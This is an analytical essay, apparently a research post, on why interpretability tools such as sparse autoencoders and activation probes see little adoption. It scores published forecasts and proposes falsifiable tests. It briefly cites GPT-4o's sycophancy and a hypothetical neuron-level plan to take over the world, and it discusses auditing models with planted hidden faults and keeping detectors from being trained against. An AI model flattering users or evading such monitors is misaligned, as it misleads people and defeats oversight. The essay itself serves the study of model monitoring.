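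Potts defends the field, but he gives an example that counts against this view. In 2025 GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, analysis of circuits or activations played no part. Potts adds that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would still invest seriously in interpretability, for the time when behavioural tests start to fail.

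If white-box tools have gone unused because black-box methods were sufficient, they should remain unused even after they improve. Uptake should rise when black-box methods get worse, even if the white-box tools haven't changed. In 2026, written reasoning became less reliable and developers showed more interest in model internals. This fits the view that black-box methods had been sufficient at least as well as it fits the engineering-readiness view.

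The commercial benefit may also be too small. Customers rarely give a company credit for preventing a harm they never learn of, so adoption would rise after new laws and incidents, then fall as people forgot them. Amodei is more optimistic about the market in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He says Anthropic will try to use interpretability for a "unique advantage", particularly in industries that pay a premium for explanations. He notes that the law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using opaque models. Lending is therefore a useful place to look, because demand for explanations there doesn't depend on an AI developer's safety budget.

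The commercial evidence so far is mixed. According to a notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company had deprecated its SAE demonstration interface and API by February 2026. Demand may have been weak, or Goodfire may have been replacing an early product with a better one. It now sells Silico, a research platform it first built for itself, for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. That is $12,000 a year, which is little compared with an engineer's salary, so if ordinary machine learning teams still don't buy it, the price is unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI's reported offer for Goodfire suggests that at least one buyer sees a large benefit, though perhaps mostly from gaining its staff.

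Developers may also deliberately hold back from using interpretability tools. They have good reason not to train against a detector they want to keep trustworthy, and some may worry that understanding models better would also help make them more capable. *Against Almost Every Theory* raises that concern, and Casper shares it. This rival explanation predicts that a developer will use internals to investigate incidents and monitor models but keep them out of rewards. It doesn't explain why a developer would ignore a good tool for choosing training data, where the risk of spoiling a detector is much smaller.

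Finally, perhaps only the simplest tools are absorbed. Nanda's account of steering Sonnet 4.5, where one pair of prompts did what elaborate methods could not, fits this explanation. So does SAE features' weaker performance than raw activations in detection tasks, which the podcast Latent Space discusses in an episode on Goodfire's work. Both this explanation and the engineering-readiness view predict the success of linear probes, so that success doesn't favor either. If an elaborate tool won a fair comparison, the engineering-readiness view predicts that engineers would adopt it, while this explanation predicts that they would decide it was too much trouble.

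More than one of these explanations could be right, because circuit tracing and rewards computed from activations may face different obstacles. Evidence about one method should therefore change opinions about other methods only a little.

### "Not mature yet"

Some sceptics think explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. Potts replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that the difficulty of biology hasn't discouraged biologists. Other sceptics think analysis is overrated in what is really an engineering field. Potts compares this to telling structural engineers that they don't need models of wind shear.

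Potts also challenges the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's claim that simple systems, scaled up, beat systems built around human knowledge. His counterexample is how language models keep track of word order. By studying what transformers had learned, researchers found better schemes for encoding position, which helped make today's long context windows possible. Scaling up the old scheme wouldn't have been enough. In reply to people who say interpretability never improves models, he cites other cases, including a 2013 attribution method that Zeiler and Fergus used to find a better image classifier.

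These are good reasons to keep doing the research. They are less helpful for judging whether adoption is waiting on better tools, because they include no date by which the benefits should appear. Potts ends with a list of fields that people once thought irrelevant but that eventually proved useful, such as number theory before modern encryption. The list leaves out fields that stayed obscure, and there may be many more of those. People could also make the same comparison to number theory in defense of any unused method.

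The same difficulty affects more specific defences. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that some future form of SAE might be useful even if current ones are not, though it separates this hope from a belief in today's SAEs. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the loss of interest an overcorrection. Both could easily be right, but if a supporter treats every unused tool as immature, the conditional claim can never fail. This is easy to do without noticing when the research agenda is long, because a supporter can always find an unsolved problem among those that Sharkey and colleagues collected.

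Changing a claim after a failure can be legitimate. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues concede that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Other researchers can test this new claim with planted behaviours or flaws in data. The concession should still be recorded, because a supporter who predicted that SAEs would outperform other methods at classification was wrong, even if SAEs later prove excellent at discovery.

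Early successes need as much caution as early failures. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first published their work on SAE probes as a blog post titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* After they strengthened the baselines, their results became substantially more negative, and they changed the title. Starting the two-year clock for uptake at the first version would have made an immature tool look mature but unused.

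### Casper's predictions

Casper has tried harder than most to state in advance what would count as progress. In May 2024, before Anthropic published its large study of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, he assigned probabilities to ten things the paper might do. He gave a 99% chance that people would look at features and find them sensible, 95% that the researchers would turn a few hand-picked features up or down, and 80% that the paper would include a cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful kind of task.

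The other seven would have been closer to practical value, and he thought them unlikely. He gave a 25% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that had appeared in the SAE's training data, but only 5% to fixing a new bug that had not appeared there. He gave 20% to fine-tuning through SAE features and beating standard methods, and 15% to detecting anomalous inputs.

Anthropic's paper did the first three and none of the rest. Casper's scoring rule gave a paper 1 − p points for doing something he had assigned probability p, and −p points for not doing it. Added up, that is

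score = (number of things done) − (sum of the probabilities)

The probabilities added up to 3.74, so the paper scored 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. A negative score means the paper did less than Casper had expected. He concluded in *EIS XIII* that the work was useful science but did not yet show that SAEs were competitive with other tools.

In October 2024 he made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This time every prediction required the SAE to compete with suitable baselines. He gave a 60% chance to repairing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained, and a 10% to 20% chance to each of the others, which included finding new attacks on a model and making arbitrary edits to its behaviour.

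Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Casper's forecast depended on how a team divides its work into papers. He said his team would probably publish a good result on any one of the eight at once instead of waiting for more. Casper's probabilities totaled 165%, and Shah thought they should total well under 100%, at least for a paper from DeepMind. He recommended asking how likely each result was by a specific date. Casper replied that expecting 1.65 results from one paper didn't seem crazy to him, but he promised not to complain if the next paper did only one thing and did it really well.

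Shah had the stronger argument in this exchange. He also pointed out that DeepMind might publish a paper that did none of the eight, such as one with negative results. DeepMind published such a paper five months later, the report by Smith and colleagues. Under Casper's rule that report would score −1.65, as would a paper that never attempted a practical task. The rule can't distinguish a tool that failed from one that nobody tried, and only the failure is evidence about maturity. A deadline fixes the problem of how teams package their work, but a forecaster who wants to learn about the tool also needs to record whether anyone ran the comparison.

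### Two forecasting markets

Casper's first ten items became a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. The question, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, was whether there would be evidence by 26 May 2025 that researchers had publicly accomplished at least eight of the ten on a model at least roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market probability was 16% at one point before the market closed. Its creator presumed the answer was no, left a short period for anyone to argue otherwise, and resolved it NO on 2 June.

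This result is almost no evidence against SAEs, because the threshold for YES was so high. Anthropic had already done three of the items, so YES required five of the remaining seven. If we take Casper's probabilities for those seven and treat the items as independent, the chance of five or more is about 1 in 1,600. The true chance was higher, because his estimates were for a single paper and the market gave the whole field a year. But suppose an optimist gave NO a 95% chance and a sceptic gave it 99%. Someone who thought the two were equally likely to be right would, after seeing NO, still give the optimist a 49% chance of being right.

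Nanda had posted a better question, which was whether anyone would beat the baselines on a practical task within a year using SAEs or a similar technique. In October 2024 the market gave this a 63% chance, which Casper thought was surprisingly low. Over the next six months, the teams led by Wu, Kantamneni and Smith all published comparisons that were mostly unfavourable to SAEs. These results were discouraging for anyone who had followed Casper's recommendation to bet yes, although one convincing success elsewhere would have been enough to win. Such a question is informative because optimists and sceptics disagree about the answer.

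### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei's 2025 essay contains the most prominent forecast of when interpretability will mature. He wrote that Anthropic aims for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models, a true "MRI for AI". He expects such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic evaluates and deploys its most capable models, so his position is close to the engineering-readiness view.

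His goal needs definitions before anyone can score it. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, but a fair judge would allow until 31 December 2027. "Most model problems" is harder to define, but planting the faults, as in an auditing game, would make the total number known. An outside team could train 40 copies of a current Claude model with different hidden faults and 40 clean copies, then test Anthropic's white-box tools on all 80. The goal would be met if the tools identified more than half of the faults and raised false alarms on at most 4 clean copies. For comparison, the average with white-box tools was 46.9% on the easiest models in AuditBench.

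Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the judge should also check whether a white-box tool flagged each problem Anthropic discloses during 2027 before anyone noticed bad behaviour. Using interpretability to explain an incident afterwards is valuable, but it doesn't count as detecting the problem.

If Anthropic misses this target, that would count against the forecast but not against the conditional claim, since engineers can't adopt a scan that doesn't exist. In December 2026 the company's interpretability team set itself an 18-month horizon, which gives a second date to check, around June 2028. If both dates pass with little progress, that would be a reason to trust the 2030s date less as well.

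### Are neural networks already legible?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks maturity is much closer than the field had assumed. His essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026, challenges the idea of superposition, which is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by packing unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers built SAEs largely because of this idea, to separate the concepts again.

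Cammarata now disputes evidence he helped to establish. Researchers had long cited a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, as an arbitrary mixture because it responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He also describes neurons in language models that grow related offshoots as they learn. For example, one responded to "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

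In an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can be active) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning, whereas his 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7%.

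The main problem with the 70% figure is how one decides that a neuron has "one main meaning", since the standard error for a sample of 500 is only about 2 points. The 2023 project used cruder automated tools, so the jump from 1.7% to 70% reflects both better tools and a different way of judging. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda objects that the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. He called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata describes it as a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and quotes academics who want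 peer review before anyone draws large conclusions.

Nanda's other objection, which matters more for adoption, is that knowing the main meaning of each neuron doesn't guarantee a complete picture of what the network does. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. An auditor who had labelled both neurons correctly would still miss the plan.

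In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball of OpenAI writes that if someone "solved" interpretability, engineers could turn down a model's tendency to deceive and run something close to a perfect brain scan on it while it works. He also warns that Cammarata may be right about the finding but wrong about what it means. That caution is sensible, because a readable neuron isn't necessarily useful. Linear probes already read activations with very little compute, and engineers will want to know whether a labelled neuron detects deception better than a probe does.

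If Cammarata is right, the engineering-readiness view becomes easier to test. Engineers would no longer need to train a new dictionary for every model, which is one of the main drawbacks of SAEs. The test is whether, by 31 December 2027, a team outside Goodfire shows that a tool based on labelled neurons beats a linear probe or a black-box auditor at a task chosen in advance. If most neurons turn out to be readable but no team shows this by then, legibility wasn't the main obstacle, and the case that black-box methods suffice gets stronger. If a tool does win but ordinary teams still aren't using it by the end of 2029, that would be strong evidence against the conditional claim.

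### Adverse observations for each test

The thresholds and deadlines below are proposals. Their exact values matter less than fixing them before the results arrive.

| Test | Observation against the view | Where to look | Deadline | Rival it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | In a rerun of AuditBench that lets white-box tools choose their own prompts, the best black-box tool still leads by at least 5 points | A paper from people who built neither tool | 31 December 2027 | Black-box methods suffice |
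| Cost | A developer removes probes that add 1% or less to computation, though no replacement is more accurate | System cards and safeguards papers | 31 December 2027 | Black-box methods suffice if a text classifier takes over, small benefit if nothing does |
| Cost | Plain-English descriptions of activations become ten times cheaper and no less accurate, yet no developer uses them to monitor training | Developers' research posts and system cards | 31 December 2028 | Only the simplest tools |
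| Routine use | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI add release rules based on behavioural tests but none based on a white-box result | Safety frameworks | 31 December 2027 | Black-box methods suffice |
| Routine use | Rewards from a frozen copy's activations beat a text-only reward model by 5 points, and all three companies decline to use them, saying they want to protect their detectors | Outside comparisons, then company policies | 31 December 2028 | Developers hold back on purpose |
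| No specialists | OpenAI's white-box monitoring of training ends when Goodfire's researchers leave | Reports from either company | 31 December 2027 | Small benefit |
| No specialists | An elaborate tool wins a fair comparison by 5 points, yet two years later only interpretability researchers run it | The comparison, then users' own accounts | 31 December 2029 | Only the simplest tools |

Some of these observations would be much stronger evidence than others. A poor result on AuditBench would weaken the forecast that tools are about to mature, but it would not affect the conditional claim. The comparison also needs enough runs, because near a 50% success rate, a 5-point gap between two tools equals two standard errors only if each tool gets about 800 independent runs.

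The absence of a white-box release rule is also fairly weak evidence, because a supporter can reasonably answer that the steering test isn't ready to support such a rule while gullibility could explain its results. If someone publishes a control that rules out gullibility and developers still don't write a rule, that answer will no longer work.

The observation about cheaper descriptions would be much more damaging. If engineers fix the two defects that Anthropic has acknowledged, cost and invented details, and still nobody uses the tool, supporters of the engineering-readiness view will have been wrong about what was preventing its use. An elaborate tool that outperforms the alternatives but is never used outside the laboratory would be worse still, because it would meet the earlier definition of maturity and remain unused.

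The best evidence for the engineering-readiness view would be that a tool improves, independent teams confirm the improvement, and at least two developers adopt the tool within two years, with no law or incident in between. Anthropic's probes are a partial example, since the company deployed them soon after there was evidence that they cut costs. But probes are also among the simplest tools, so the example can't count against the rival view that only simple tools will spread.

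OpenAI's wider use of activation classifiers is harder to credit to better tools. It followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and nothing suggests that probes suddenly improved that summer. The incident made OpenAI willing to give up more for monitoring. If a developer adopts a tool after an accident, and the tool hasn't changed since the developer last declined to use it, the adoption favours the small-benefit explanation, because the accident changed the benefit.

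### How far to update

Suppose someone starts at even odds between the engineering-readiness view and its rivals taken together. They then learn that a mature tool has gone unused for two years. They judge that this had a probability of 0.1 if the view is true and 0.5 if one of the rivals is. (All the probabilities here are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the view is

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 17%

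The observation was five times as likely under the rival views, so even odds on the engineering-readiness view fell to 1 to 5. Someone who started out 80% confident in the view would fall to about 44%. A second independent case with the same probabilities would take someone who started at even odds down to about 4%. But companies rarely decide independently, because they hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers, so a second company that ignores the tool should count for less than in this calculation.

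The calculation also assumes that the observer knows nobody uses the tool. Usually an outsider knows only that nobody has mentioned using it. Let u be the probability that a developer uses the tool, and d the probability that it says so if it does. Then

probability of silence = 1 − u × d

In the example, u is 0.9 under the view and 0.5 under the rivals. If developers who use the tool disclose it 30% of the time, silence has a probability of 0.73 under the view and 0.85 under the rivals. Someone who starts at even odds should then lower their probability for the view only to 46%, compared with 17% if they knew that the tool was unused. Silence is much weaker evidence than known non-use because a silent developer may well be using the tool.

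A public report of use keeps its value as evidence even when developers seldom disclose. Its probability is u × d, and if d is the same under both hypotheses, it cancels out. The remaining ratio of 0.9 to 0.5 raises the view's probability from 50% to 64%. So when disclosure is rare, confirmed uses deserve much more weight than silence. This helps the view's supporters, but they could abuse it by treating every silent company as a secret user.

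A developer's silence is especially poor evidence for choosing among the rival explanations, although some make silence more likely than others. A developer that holds back on purpose may say nothing about a detector because describing it would help attackers evade it. A developer that found the benefit too small has less reason to hide this, but few companies publish lists of tools they decided against.

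Better disclosure would make non-use easier to interpret. In 2025, Amodei proposed that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring the tests themselves because the techniques were too undeveloped for a law to specify. If such a rule raised d to 0.8, the same silence would lower the probability of the view from 50% to 32%. Outside assessors who can see a company's training runs could provide stronger evidence by confirming that a tool is available and that nobody there uses it.
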